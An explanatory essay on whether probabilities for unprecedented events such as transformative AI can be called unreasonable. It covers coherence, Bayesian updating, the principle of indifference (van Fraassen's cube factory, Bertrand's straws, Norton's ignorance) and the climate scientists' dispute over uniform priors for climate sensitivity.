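# When a probability for an unprecedented event counts as unreasonable

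## Credences, deep uncertainty and what "unreasonable" can mean

A probability can describe how often something happens, as when an insurer counts house fires, or how strongly a person believes it will happen. For an event that has never occurred, there is nothing to count, so a probability can only express a degree of belief. Philosophers call this a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence are about credences, and people on each side sometimes call the other side's numbers unreasonable.

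Suppose two people ask whether transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years. Both know the field, have read the same papers, and agree on what would count as an arrival. One gives the event a probability of 1% and the other gives it 50%. It is hard to say what mistake either person has made, though it is natural to think that at least one of them has made one.

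Real disputes tend to be narrower. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how likely it was that an intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI) would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

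Disputes can also arise because people define the event differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 20% by 2039. Someone using a looser definition could give a much higher probability for the same year without disagreeing about what will happen.

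Even once the definition is fixed, calling a credence "unreasonable" can mean five different things: that it is incoherent, meaning it conflicts with the holder's other credences; that the evidence doesn't support it; that a bad method produced it; that it is a poor guide to action; or that its holder can't justify it to anyone else. A credence can have one of these faults without the others, so critics are hard to answer unless they specify which one they mean.

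### Coherence

Coherence requires a person's credences to obey the laws of probability. No credence can be negative, a certain truth gets a credence of 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

The usual argument for requiring coherent credences is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If credences set the prices at which bets are acceptable, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $105 to receive $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. But belief and betting are less closely linked than this, since someone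 who hates gambling may turn down a good bet. Some philosophers therefore prefer a different argument, that incoherent credences are always less accurate overall than some coherent set the person could have held instead.

Neither person in the puzzle faces a sure loss. Suppose a winning ticket pays $100. The person at 50% would pay $50 for a ticket on transformative AI and $50 for a ticket against it, while the person at 1% would pay $1 and $99. Each spends $100 and gets $100 back. A third party could profit by buying a ticket on the event from the person at 1% for $1 and selling it to the person at 50% for $50, but this only shows that the two disagree. Coherence constrains one person's credences, so two coherent people can disagree by any amount.

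The coherence requirement does have some force when a person holds several related credences. Anyone who gives 50% to transformative AI arriving within ten years must give at least 50% to its arriving within twenty. Suppose the same person also believes that transformative AI cannot arrive without a huge expansion of electricity supply, and gives only 30% to that expansion happening within ten years. The person must then revise the 50%, the 30% or the belief about electricity, but coherence doesn't determine which.

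### From 1% to 50%

Bayes' rule describes how a coherent person's credence should change with new evidence. The credence held before the evidence is the prior. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its negation:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone with a 1% credence that transformative AI will arrive within ten years needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%, because 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Two independent pieces of evidence with ratios of about 10 each would be enough, as would seven with ratios of 2, whose product is 128. Going from 50% down to 1% takes equally strong evidence against the claim.

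Suppose both people receive the same news and agree that its likelihood ratio is 10. The person at 1% moves to about 9%, and the person at 50% moves to about 91%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 99. That factor will never shrink if they keep agreeing about the weight of each new item, so their disagreement must come from their priors or from how they weighed the evidence they already had. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, coherent people must expect their opinions to converge as shared evidence accumulates indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard worry that convergence may take too long, which seems decisive for a question with a ten-year deadline.

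Another way to compare the numbers is to convert them to yearly chances. If the chance of arrival is h every year, the chance of no arrival in ten years is (1 − h)^10. A 50% chance of no arrival in ten years gives an h of about 6.7%, or one in fifteen, and a 99% chance gives about 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

A constant yearly chance is a simplification that neither person has to accept, but it helps show what their estimates imply. At 0.1% a year, the chance of arrival over a century is still under 10%. Someone who gives 1% to the next decade and a high figure to this century must therefore expect the yearly chance to climb steeply after the decade ends, and should be able to give some reason why. For the person at 50%, a constant chance of 6.7% a year makes arrival within thirty years about 87% likely.

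If one person gives the event a 1% chance of happening within a decade and another gives it 50%, waiting will not settle their disagreement quickly unless the event occurs. Its occurrence within the decade is 50 times more probable on the second view, but a decade without it is only about twice as probable on the first. Ten years without the event would therefore be mild evidence for the lower number, and five years would be weaker evidence.

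### The event and its absence

Assigning 1% to the event means being 99% confident that a decade of technological change will not bring it about. That is a more confident position than 50%, which favors neither outcome, although many people feel that 1% is the more modest answer. Applied to this question alone, the rule "do not be very confident without strong evidence" therefore counts against 1%.

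Defenders of the low number will reply that modesty means starting with low credence in bold, specific claims. This is partly right, because there are many specific futures that exclude one another, and credences in them can sum to no more than 1. Nobody can coherently give 50% to each of three rival predictions. But it is hard to decide which claim here is the specific one. "Transformative AI within ten years" covers many routes to arrival, and "no transformative AI within ten years" also covers many futures, including a technical stall, a treaty that halts development, and very capable systems that businesses adopt slowly. Giving the two claims equal credence because we have no reason to favour either applies the principle of indifference, which has well-known problems.

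A better defence of 1% is that hardly any decade in history has brought a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. This argument rests on a judgement that the coming decade will resemble past ones, rather than on modesty.

### Credences of 0 and 1

Regularity, a widely held rule, requires a credence above 0 for any logically possible claim, and therefore a credence below 1 for its negation. Under Bayes' rule, prior odds of 0 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still 0, so a person who gives transformative AI a credence of exactly 0 cannot raise it by updating on evidence, however strong. There is also a betting argument for the rule. A person with a credence of 1 in a claim would pay $100 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true, a bet that could lose money but could not make any.

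The rule against credences of 0 and 1 has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from always tails to always heads. That person's credence that the bias is exactly 0.5 is 0, because a single point has no width, yet their state of mind seems coherent. Examples of this kind depend on a continuum of possibilities. A yes-or-no question about the next ten years does not have to involve one, so there is still a good case for avoiding 0 and 1 there.

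Regularity is still compatible with a credence of 1%. It requires only that evidence be able to change a credence, however small that credence is. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 would raise a credence of 1% to 50%, while a credence of one in a million would need a ratio of 999,999. Both credences satisfy regularity, so a critic who thinks one in a million is absurd for transformative AI needs some further principle.

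### When there may be no number to give

Economists have long doubted that probabilities for unprecedented events mean much. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated three sorts of probability. The chance of rolling a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance of a house fire comes from records of many roughly similar houses. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar cases to tabulate, and has only an estimate. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved the word "uncertainty" for the kind people cannot measure.

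Later writers often oversimplify the chapter by citing this distinction as a ban on probabilities for unique events. Knight insisted that the manufacturer does form a judgement of probability, and also a judgement of how far to trust it. He thought that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so some loose comparison is nearly always possible.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, went further. He held that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability about matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote, though he conceded that the need to act compels people to behave exactly as if they had such a probability. If Keynes was right, his argument applies to 1% as much as to 50%, so a sceptic cannot cite him against the high number and then offer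 a low one. Some philosophers would use a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, to represent the state of mind of someone who accepts his argument.

These conditions are now called deep uncertainty, meaning that there is no agreed model, no agreed list of outcomes, or no agreed probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, uses a slightly different definition, which covers disagreement about models, probabilities and how to value the outcomes. Values matter a great deal to a decision but have no bearing on how likely an event is.

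*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that catastrophic harms from the most advanced AI go beyond Knight's problem, because analysts cannot even list the events that need probabilities. This matters less for a clearly defined yes-or-no question, which has only two possible outcomes. But anyone who estimates the probability of a yes by adding up scenarios will leave out the ones nobody thought of.

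### The other four charges

Both numbers can be held coherently, so a critic of either must have one of the other four charges in mind. Most people probably mean that the evidence doesn't support the credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example of a coherent person who still seems unreasonable. After seeing a hundred black ravens and no others, most people expect the next one to be black, but under some coherent priors the hundred ravens give no reason to expect this. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, so they cannot fault a person with such priors. Anyone who does must hold that evidence restricts priors further, and explain how tightly. On the strictest view, uniqueness, a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to a claim, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Permissivists allow more than one attitude but may still rule out 1% or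 50%.

The charge of bad method concerns how a person arrived at the number. Because a sound method can produce a number that looks foolish afterwards and a coin flip can produce a good one, the obvious test is a track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments that mostly concern short-range politics and economics, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. That is a reason to trust superforecasters' low numbers on AI somewhat less than their general record would suggest. It is much weaker evidence about their forecasts of transformative AI, since a forecaster can misjudge the speed of technical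 progress and still be right about how slowly economies change. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, is not enough either, because someone who answers 50% to every question and to its opposite will be perfectly calibrated while giving no information.

Whether a probability is a poor guide to action depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution would fully prevent a loss of $100 billion if transformative AI arrived within ten years. By expected value, it is worth up to $1 billion to someone who puts the probability of that arrival at 1%, and up to $50 billion to someone who puts it at 50%. Both should buy it at $500 million, but only the second should at $20 billion. In Patel's episode, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and more than 50% was not huge and that society needs a serious plan at either probability.

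Some analysts prefer to choose a strategy without first settling the probability. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes look for near-term strategies that perform well across a vast range of plausible futures and that planners can adapt later. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a related process, in which the people affected by a decision first define their objectives together and then revisit their choices as experts supply analysis. This approach works well when a cheap, adaptable option exists. When every option is expensive, someone still has to judge whether the futures that would justify the expense are likely enough to matter.

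The last charge, that a person cannot justify a credence to others, matters most when the number is meant to influence public spending or law. Knight's manufacturer may have excellent judgement and be unable to explain it, which is tolerable while only the manufacturer's own capital is at stake. Pointing to credible people who share the view helps a little. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take seriously the idea that superintelligence is imminent. Their support is a reason for an outsider not to dismiss the view, but it doesn't let the outsider check their reasoning. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure that would make more of the reasoning checkable. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters gives each scenario a probability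 and a cost. An outsider could then object to a particular scenario, or to the probability or cost assigned to it.

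## Van Fraassen's cube factory and the 50% given out of ignorance

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. Nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and he thought today's AI forecasters were no better placed. He favored "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. AI destroying humanity was a distant possibility, but so was every other future, so he concluded that the risk "simply should not impress you very much".

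The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to move from "we can't predict anything about this" to "it'll be fine". Cowen had not quite done that, since he expected AI to do more good than harm, supported work on making it safe, and argued for going ahead largely on the grounds that standing still was no longer an option. But his remark about distant possibilities is an argument about probability, and Alexander tried three ways of making sense of it.

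One argument for a low probability starts from the base rate. It holds that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so the chance stays very low without a strong case to the contrary. Alexander's counterexample is a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, but that would be a poor reason to stop worrying. There is no base rate for alien starships or for AI that surpasses humans, and Alexander could get a substitute close to 0% or 100% by choosing which past events to count.

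Another way is to count outcomes. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium for their reactor, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. Someone who lists a hundred outcomes, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, might put the danger at 1%, and a more inventive person could list enough to get it below 0.5%. Alexander objected that this works only if the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possible visits than another of Alexander's scenarios, in which the aliens' religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years.

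The last way is to give any unproven claim no chance of being true. Alexander recalled doctors who dismissed the idea that the new coronavirus could spread between people because there was no evidence for it, though nobody had yet studied it. People who can't prove something either way still have to make a best guess.

Alexander then argued that a person who is totally uncertain about a question such as "are bloxors greeblic?" should answer 50%, and that anyone who gives another number must be relying on something besides ignorance. His own 33% estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction came from thinking about the question a lot, not from this rule.

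Every detailed future can be "distant" at once, but "AI destroys humanity" and "AI does not destroy humanity" cannot both be distant. If survival is nearly certain, the reason must be something other than unpredictability. Cowen also argued that destruction is easier to describe than creation, so people who argue for long about an open future talk themselves into pessimism. That might justify lowering a number that someone reached by long argument, but it doesn't show how far to lower it.

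Alexander's 50% is open to the objection that Alexander made against counting scenarios, because it also comes from counting scenarios, in this case two. A statement and its negation are not necessarily equally specific either. "The aliens kill everyone" is a fairly specific outcome, while "the aliens do not kill everyone" covers all the others on the list.

### The principle of indifference

Alexander's rule is a simple case of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The idea is as old as probability theory. In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen traces it to a 1678 note in which Leibniz held that equally possible cases have the same probability and that metaphysics could prove this. Laplace later defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases,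 and called cases equally possible when we are equally uncertain of them. Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921.

Treating possibilities as equally likely out of ignorance has had some successes. In the eighteenth century Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor will cross one of a set of parallel lines spaced two needle-lengths apart. Treating every position and angle of the needle as equally likely gives a chance of 1/π, or about 32%, and experiments have agreed closely. This seems to derive a fact about the world from ignorance alone. Another explanation is that people who drop needles carelessly do scatter them evenly, which is a fact about people and needles.

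The principle of indifference can give conflicting probabilities when there is more than one way to list the possibilities. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) repeats Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. With no other information, each country gets 1/3. But if the list is France or the British Isles, France gets 1/2. Keynes's remedy was to ban the principle wherever one list is just a finer or coarser version of another. That is workable for a short list of countries, though someone could still ask why Great Britain should count as one place when it contains England, Scotland and Wales.

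### The cube factory

Van Fraassen's best-known example has no short list to fall back on. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about it. What is the chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot? (Van Fraassen's own cubes measure up to 2 cm, which makes no difference to the answers.)

If we are indifferent over the length of the side, the answer is 1/2, because half a foot is halfway along the range. But a cube with a half-foot side has faces of a quarter of a square foot and a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot, so we could have asked the same question about area or volume.

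| Quantity treated indifferently | Possible values | Values that count | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of side | 0 to 1 foot | up to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 1 square foot | up to 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 cubic foot | up to 1/8 | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes, so at most one of the answers can be right. Spreading credence evenly over length puts half of it in the smallest eighth of the volume range, so credence can't be spread evenly over all three quantities at once.

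The usual response is that the question is badly posed, because we can't answer it until someone tells us which quantity varies evenly. Van Fraassen thinks this gives up the principle of indifference, which was meant to supply a probability when information was missing. If we must already know which quantity to spread our credence over, the principle adds nothing to that knowledge. Climate scientists have met the same difficulty when choosing a prior for how much the planet will warm.

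### Nested dates

Forecasts of AI quickly run into this problem because the questions involve dates. Suppose someone claims to know nothing about when transformative AI will arrive and follows Alexander's rule. They give a 50% chance that it arrives before 2030 and a 50% chance that it arrives before 2040. The chance that it arrives during the 2030s is the second number minus the first, so it must be zero. Someone who claims to know nothing is therefore certain that it won't arrive in that decade. But the rule also gives 50% if someone asks directly about the 2030s, which contradicts the zero.

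The person could instead divide all the possible futures once and give each part the same probability. That avoids the contradiction, but the probability of the event then depends on how they divide the futures.

| Division of the future | Before 2030 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, or not | 50% | at least 50% |
| Before 2040, or not | at most 50% | 50% |
| Rest of the 2020s, each decade to 2100, "later or never" (9 parts) | 11% | 22% |
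| Each year from 2027 to 2099, "later or never" (74 parts) | 4% | 18% |
| Each year from 2027 to 2326, "later or never" (301 parts) | 1% | 4% |

So both numbers in the dispute can come from the same professed ignorance. The person at 50% has divided the future into two possibilities and the person at 1% has divided it into 301, and neither division obviously represents ignorance better. "Later or never" is also only one of the 301 possibilities, so a person who reaches 1% this way must be more than 99% sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2326, which few sceptics would want to claim. Answering 50% to the question about 2030 doesn't commit a person to this.

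### Jaynes's straws

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that philosophers had given up on the principle too early. He took up a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Someone tosses a long straw at random onto a circle drawn on the floor. If the straw crosses the circle, what is the chance that the part inside is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits in the circle? The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether we spread credence evenly over the straw's distance from the centre, the points where it cuts the circumference, or the position of the midpoint of the part inside.

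Jaynes proposed to be indifferent between versions of the problem instead of between outcomes. Bertrand had not specified the circle's size or position, so if the problem has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when the circle shrinks or moves a little. Changing the size rules out 1/3, because straws that cut one circle evenly around its circumference would not do so on a smaller circle inside it. Moving the circle sideways rules out 1/4, leaving 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then stood and tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution.

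Jaynes explained the fit by the tosser's clumsiness. Any other spread of lengths would have to differ from one circle to the next, and someone too clumsy to be sure of hitting a given circle is certainly too clumsy to arrange that. This is a good explanation, but it doesn't extend to a precise machine, which Jaynes accepted could produce any spread it was built to produce.

We can try the same method on the cubes. If it makes no difference whether we measure them in feet or centimetres, only one distribution works. It gives equal credence to equal ratios, so a side between 1 and 2 cm is as likely as one between 2 and 4 cm. Van Fraassen shows that length and area then give the same probabilities. For a cube known to have a side between 1 and 3 cm, both give a 63% chance that the side is under 2 cm. But the method works only for ranges that exclude zero. There are infinitely many halvings between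 one foot and zero, so the method can't answer the original question about the factory.

Suppose we apply this to the waiting time for transformative AI, on the ground that it shouldn't matter whether we count in months or years. Arrival within one to ten years is then as likely as arrival within ten to a hundred. If we assume a wait of between one and a hundred years, the chance that it will be under ten years is 50%. If we allow up to 10,000 years, the chance is 25%. Getting it down to 1% would take an upper limit of 10^100 years. The method tends to give high probabilities for the near future, but how high depends on the limits we choose.

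Jaynes's treatment also fails on examples that are only slightly more complicated. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water mixed, with at least 1 cc of each. What is the chance that at least half of it is water? Van Fraassen reports a calculation by Peter Milne, who applied the treatment to the share of water in the glass and got 27%, then to the ratio of wine to water and got 50%. Jaynes admitted in 1973 that the wine and water problem leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy every symmetry. Norton points out that this admission is missing from the book in which Jaynes later reused the material.

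### Symmetric evidence

Another defence weakens the principle. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances*, distinguishes two versions. The strong one requires a person with no evidence to give equal credence to every possibility. The weak one requires equal credence only where the evidence for two claims is symmetric, and does not assume that having no evidence makes it symmetric. Gallow lists Keynes and the philosopher Roger White among those who hold the weak version.

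White argues that the cube factory does not refute the weak version, the principle that turns symmetry of evidence into equal credence. Suppose our evidence is symmetric between a side under half a foot and a side over half a foot, and also among the four equal bands of face area. A cube has a side under half a foot exactly when its face area is in the smallest band. The evidence would then have to support the second band exactly as well as it supports the second, third and fourth bands together, which is absurd even before any probabilities are assigned. So one of the judgements of symmetry must be wrong, and the principle is not at fault.

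This seems right, but the principle now settles much less. It applies only when the evidence is symmetric, and it gives no way to determine whether it is. Schwarz argues more generally, in *Simplicity and indifference*, that alternatives must be similar in some respect before they deserve equal priors, and that the hard part is explaining which respect counts. The weak version gives no support to 50% for transformative AI before 2030. To get that number, someone would have to show that the evidence for arrival by then exactly balances the evidence against it. People who have looked at the evidence rarely think it balances, and someone who hasn't looked has no basis for claiming that it does.

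Norton gives a harder case for anyone who hopes to find the one correct way to divide up the possibilities. Suppose we know only that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. Spreading credence evenly over that ratio gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and doing the same for that ratio gives a 1/3 chance. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other, so nothing in either one could be a reason to apply the principle of indifference to it instead of the other.

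### Ignorance without a probability

Norton concludes that we should keep the principle and drop the assumption that ignorance is a probability. On this view, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief, which Norton labels I, in every claim that could be either true or false, including broad claims and the narrower claims that make them up. This degree of belief is not a number and cannot be added to itself.

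In one of Norton's arguments, someone is about to receive a coded message about "land" and "sea" and has two code books, identical except that each message in one is negated in the other. If the person is really ignorant, learning that the other book is in use should make no difference, so "sea" and "not sea" get the same degree of belief. So do "land and sea" and its negation. Since a narrow claim can't have more support than a broader one that follows from it, Norton shows that all these degrees must be equal.

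This avoids the problem with nested dates. "Before 2030", "before 2040" and "in the 2030s" all get I, and since I can't be subtracted from I, we aren't forced to be certain that the event won't happen in the 2030s. Alexander's rule of giving 50% to every statement we know nothing about in effect puts a number on Norton's state of ignorance, and the contradictions come from treating that number as a probability.

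The drawback is that Norton's value I can't be used to price a bet or calculate an expected value, so a person in this state has no guidance about what to do. Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, notes that others have tried to save the principle with imprecise credences. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, reaches a view close to Norton's by distinguishing measurable risk from uncertainty. Weatherson argues that we start in uncertainty, and that being entitled to treat a claim as a risk is "a cognitive achievement", which the principle of indifference makes far too easy. On either Norton's view or Weatherson's, a person who knew nothing about transformative AI would not be entitled to give it a probability of 50% or 1%.

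### The safest guess

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends the strong version on different grounds in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*. He argues that credences can be more or less accurate, and that a person with no evidence who departs from equal credences risks being more inaccurate than necessary.

A common way to measure inaccuracy is to square the difference between the credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 50% to the arrival of transformative AI scores 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who gives it 1% scores 0.0001 if it fails to arrive and 0.98 if it arrives. Any credence other than 50% can score worse than 0.25, so 50% is the only choice that makes the worst case as good as possible.

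*Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) examines this argument's reliance on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Few people live by maximin, which would rule out crossing a road for a better lunch. It is not clear why belief should be so much more cautious than action, and a person willing to risk a bad score for the chance of a very good one can reasonably choose a different probability. The argument also doesn't determine how to divide up the possibilities. Applied to the nine periods in the table of dates, it gives each a probability of 1/9.

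Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, found the more serious problem that credences of this kind make it impossible to learn from experience. Ten ravens, each either black or not, give 1,024 possible sequences. A person who gives every sequence equal credence will, after seeing nine black ravens, still give 50% to the tenth being black, because the two remaining sequences began with the same credence. A person who treated every possible year-by-year history of AI this way would learn nothing from ten years of rapid progress or ten years of stagnation. Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) still permits equal priors, however little we may like the consequences, but no longer requires them.

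### Can ignorance separate 50% from 1%?

The principle does exclude 50% in some cases. If a raffle has a hundred tickets and the organisers draw one from a well-mixed drum, ticket 37 has a 1% chance. Someone who gives it 50%, because it will either win or lose, is mistaken. But a hundred is the right number of possibilities because we know how the draw works. A critic using the principle this way against 50% for transformative AI within ten years would need similar knowledge, for instance that it is equally likely to arrive in any one of many decades. The person at 50% can deny that, perhaps because recent progress in AI makes this decade unlike the others, and the principle has no bearing on who is right.

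Without such knowledge, ignorance supports 1% no more than it supports 50%. It was therefore fair for Alexander to demand a specific case from people who give a low number and whose only reason is that AI is unpredictable. The same demand applies to anyone who gives 50% for that reason.

A rule that excluded one number and allowed the other would have to be about what reasonable people expect of the world. Schwarz suggests one in *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*. Without unusual evidence, a rational person should be confident that patterns observed so far will continue and give low credence to scenarios in which they fail, though probably no norm determines exactly how low. Under such a rule, 1% and 0.1% could both be acceptable for an event for which 50% would be far too high. To apply the rule to transformative AI, we would have to decide which pattern to project.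 The slow, steady growth of rich economies favours the low number, but the improvement of AI systems over the last several years could favour the high one.

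## Climate sensitivity and the rejection of a uniform prior

In the 2000s, climate scientists argued about a uniform prior that some of them had adopted to express ignorance about climate sensitivity, and the field has since largely moved away from it. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Nobody has observed this warming, because the concentration has not yet reached twice its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million, and the climate takes a long time to settle after any change.

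Svante Arrhenius estimated climate sensitivity at around 5 °C in 1896, and a report by Jule Charney and colleagues in 1979 gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Charney's group did not try to say how probable that range was, as Sherwood, Webb and colleagues point out in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (2020). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave the same range in 2013 and assigned it a probability of at least 66%.

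### Every degree equally likely

In the early 2000s, several groups tried to calculate a probability for each possible climate sensitivity from measurements of, for example, twentieth-century warming or the cooling after a volcanic eruption. Bayes' rule requires a prior, and many researchers chose a uniform one, which gives the same probability to every degree up to some ceiling.

The best-known defence of this practice is *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005). It showed that priors which all look like natural descriptions of ignorance can lead to very different conclusions from the same weak evidence. To avoid an arbitrary choice among them, it proposed always using a prior that is uniform in the quantity being studied, because readers expect to learn what a study shows "given no knowledge of X before the study was performed". Its upper limit for sensitivity,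 the value with a 5% chance of being exceeded, was 11.6 °C. A 2014 correction raised this to 14.5 °C after Nicholas Lewis, a critic of high estimates, found a calculation error. The IPCC also used a uniform prior in its Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, a choice that Climate Audit's *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014) traces to this argument.

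*Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, by James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, objects to what a uniform prior from 0 to 20 °C implies before anyone has seen any data. Fourteen of the twenty degrees lie above 6 °C, so the prior gives a 70% chance that sensitivity is above 6 °C. It also gives a 50% chance that sensitivity is above 10 °C, and only a 15% chance that it falls within Charney's range. Annan (2006), in *Comment on Frame et al.*, added that the prior makes a value between 10 and 20 °C ten times as likely as one between 2.5 and 3.5 °C. Lowering the upper limit to 10 °C still leaves a 40% chance that sensitivity is above 6 °C.

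No climate scientist seems to have believed anything like this. Every climate model estimate after Arrhenius was clearly below 5 °C, and simple physics also pointed to a moderate value. Carbon dioxide alone would produce about 1 °C of warming, and the extra water vapour in warmer air roughly doubles that. Warming well beyond 2 °C requires clouds to amplify it too. A uniform prior up to 20 °C gives a 90% chance to more than 2 °C, which implies that clouds very likely amplify warming, although scientists knew less about clouds than about anything else in the calculation.

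### The prior predictive check

Statisticians call this kind of test a prior predictive check. They work out what a prior implies about things they already know something about, and reconsider the prior if the implications are absurd. For example, someone studying adult heights might choose a very wide prior to be open-minded, then find it implies that one person in ten is over three metres tall. They can tell this prior is wrong without measuring anyone. A commenter under *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015) applied the check to climate by asking whether anyone, before running the model, really thought a sensitivity of 10 to 20 °C was plausible.

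The check is only fair if the background knowledge is separate from the data that will update the prior. Otherwise the same facts count twice and the result is overconfident. Annan and Hargreaves tried to avoid this by taking their prior from a 1995 survey of climate experts and updating it with satellite measurements of the Earth's radiation that other researchers first analysed more than ten years later. This gave a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.6 °C.

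To check whether a prior based on expert opinion would simply reproduce that opinion, Annan and Hargreaves tried a second prior with much more weight on extreme values, including a 15% chance of more than 6 °C. The range widened only to 1.3 to 4.2 °C. They then supposed that the satellite data had instead pointed to a sensitivity of about 9 °C, and the same prior gave a range of 6.4 to 14.3 °C. The prior would therefore not have stopped strong evidence from showing that the experts were wrong. Their claim that the 95% limit lies close to 4 °C has held up less well than their criticism of the uniform prior, because later assessments put that limit nearer to 5 °C.

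They also found that Frame and colleagues' proposal breaks the laws of probability. Suppose an instrument gives a reading of 2 for some positive quantity, with a standard error of 0.5. A prior uniform in the quantity gives a 2.3% chance that it is above 3. A prior uniform in its fourth power gives a 7.8% chance that the fourth power is above 81, which is the same claim. Someone who followed the proposal in both cases would therefore assign two different probabilities to one claim.

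A uniform prior can still be useful for displaying the results of a single study, because it leaves the shape of the likelihood function unchanged. Sherwood and colleagues use one this way in a chart. Such a chart shows how well each value fits one set of data, not how probable that value is.

### Uniform in what?

Sensitivity is not the only quantity that a researcher could treat as uniform. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the planet warms until it radiates that much more into space. If each degree of warming sends an extra L watts per square metre into space, then

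climate sensitivity = 4 / L

The feedback strength L is smaller when processes such as melting ice amplify warming. An L of 2 gives a sensitivity of 2 °C, and an L of 0.5 gives 8 °C. Sensitivities from 1 to 20 °C correspond to values of L from 4 down to 0.2. The table compares a uniform prior on sensitivity with a uniform prior on L over this range.

| Climate sensitivity | Uniform prior on sensitivity | Uniform prior on feedback strength |
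|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 °C | 3% | 35% |
| 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 16% | 47% |
| 4.5 to 6 °C | 8% | 6% |
| 6 to 20 °C | 74% | 12% |

This is the same problem as van Fraassen's cube factory, with feedback and warming in place of length and volume. A uniform prior on feedback strength favours low sensitivities because all sensitivities from 6 to 20 °C correspond to a small range of L, between 0.67 and 0.2. This prior also does badly on the check, since few scientists would give a 35% chance to a sensitivity below 1.5 °C.

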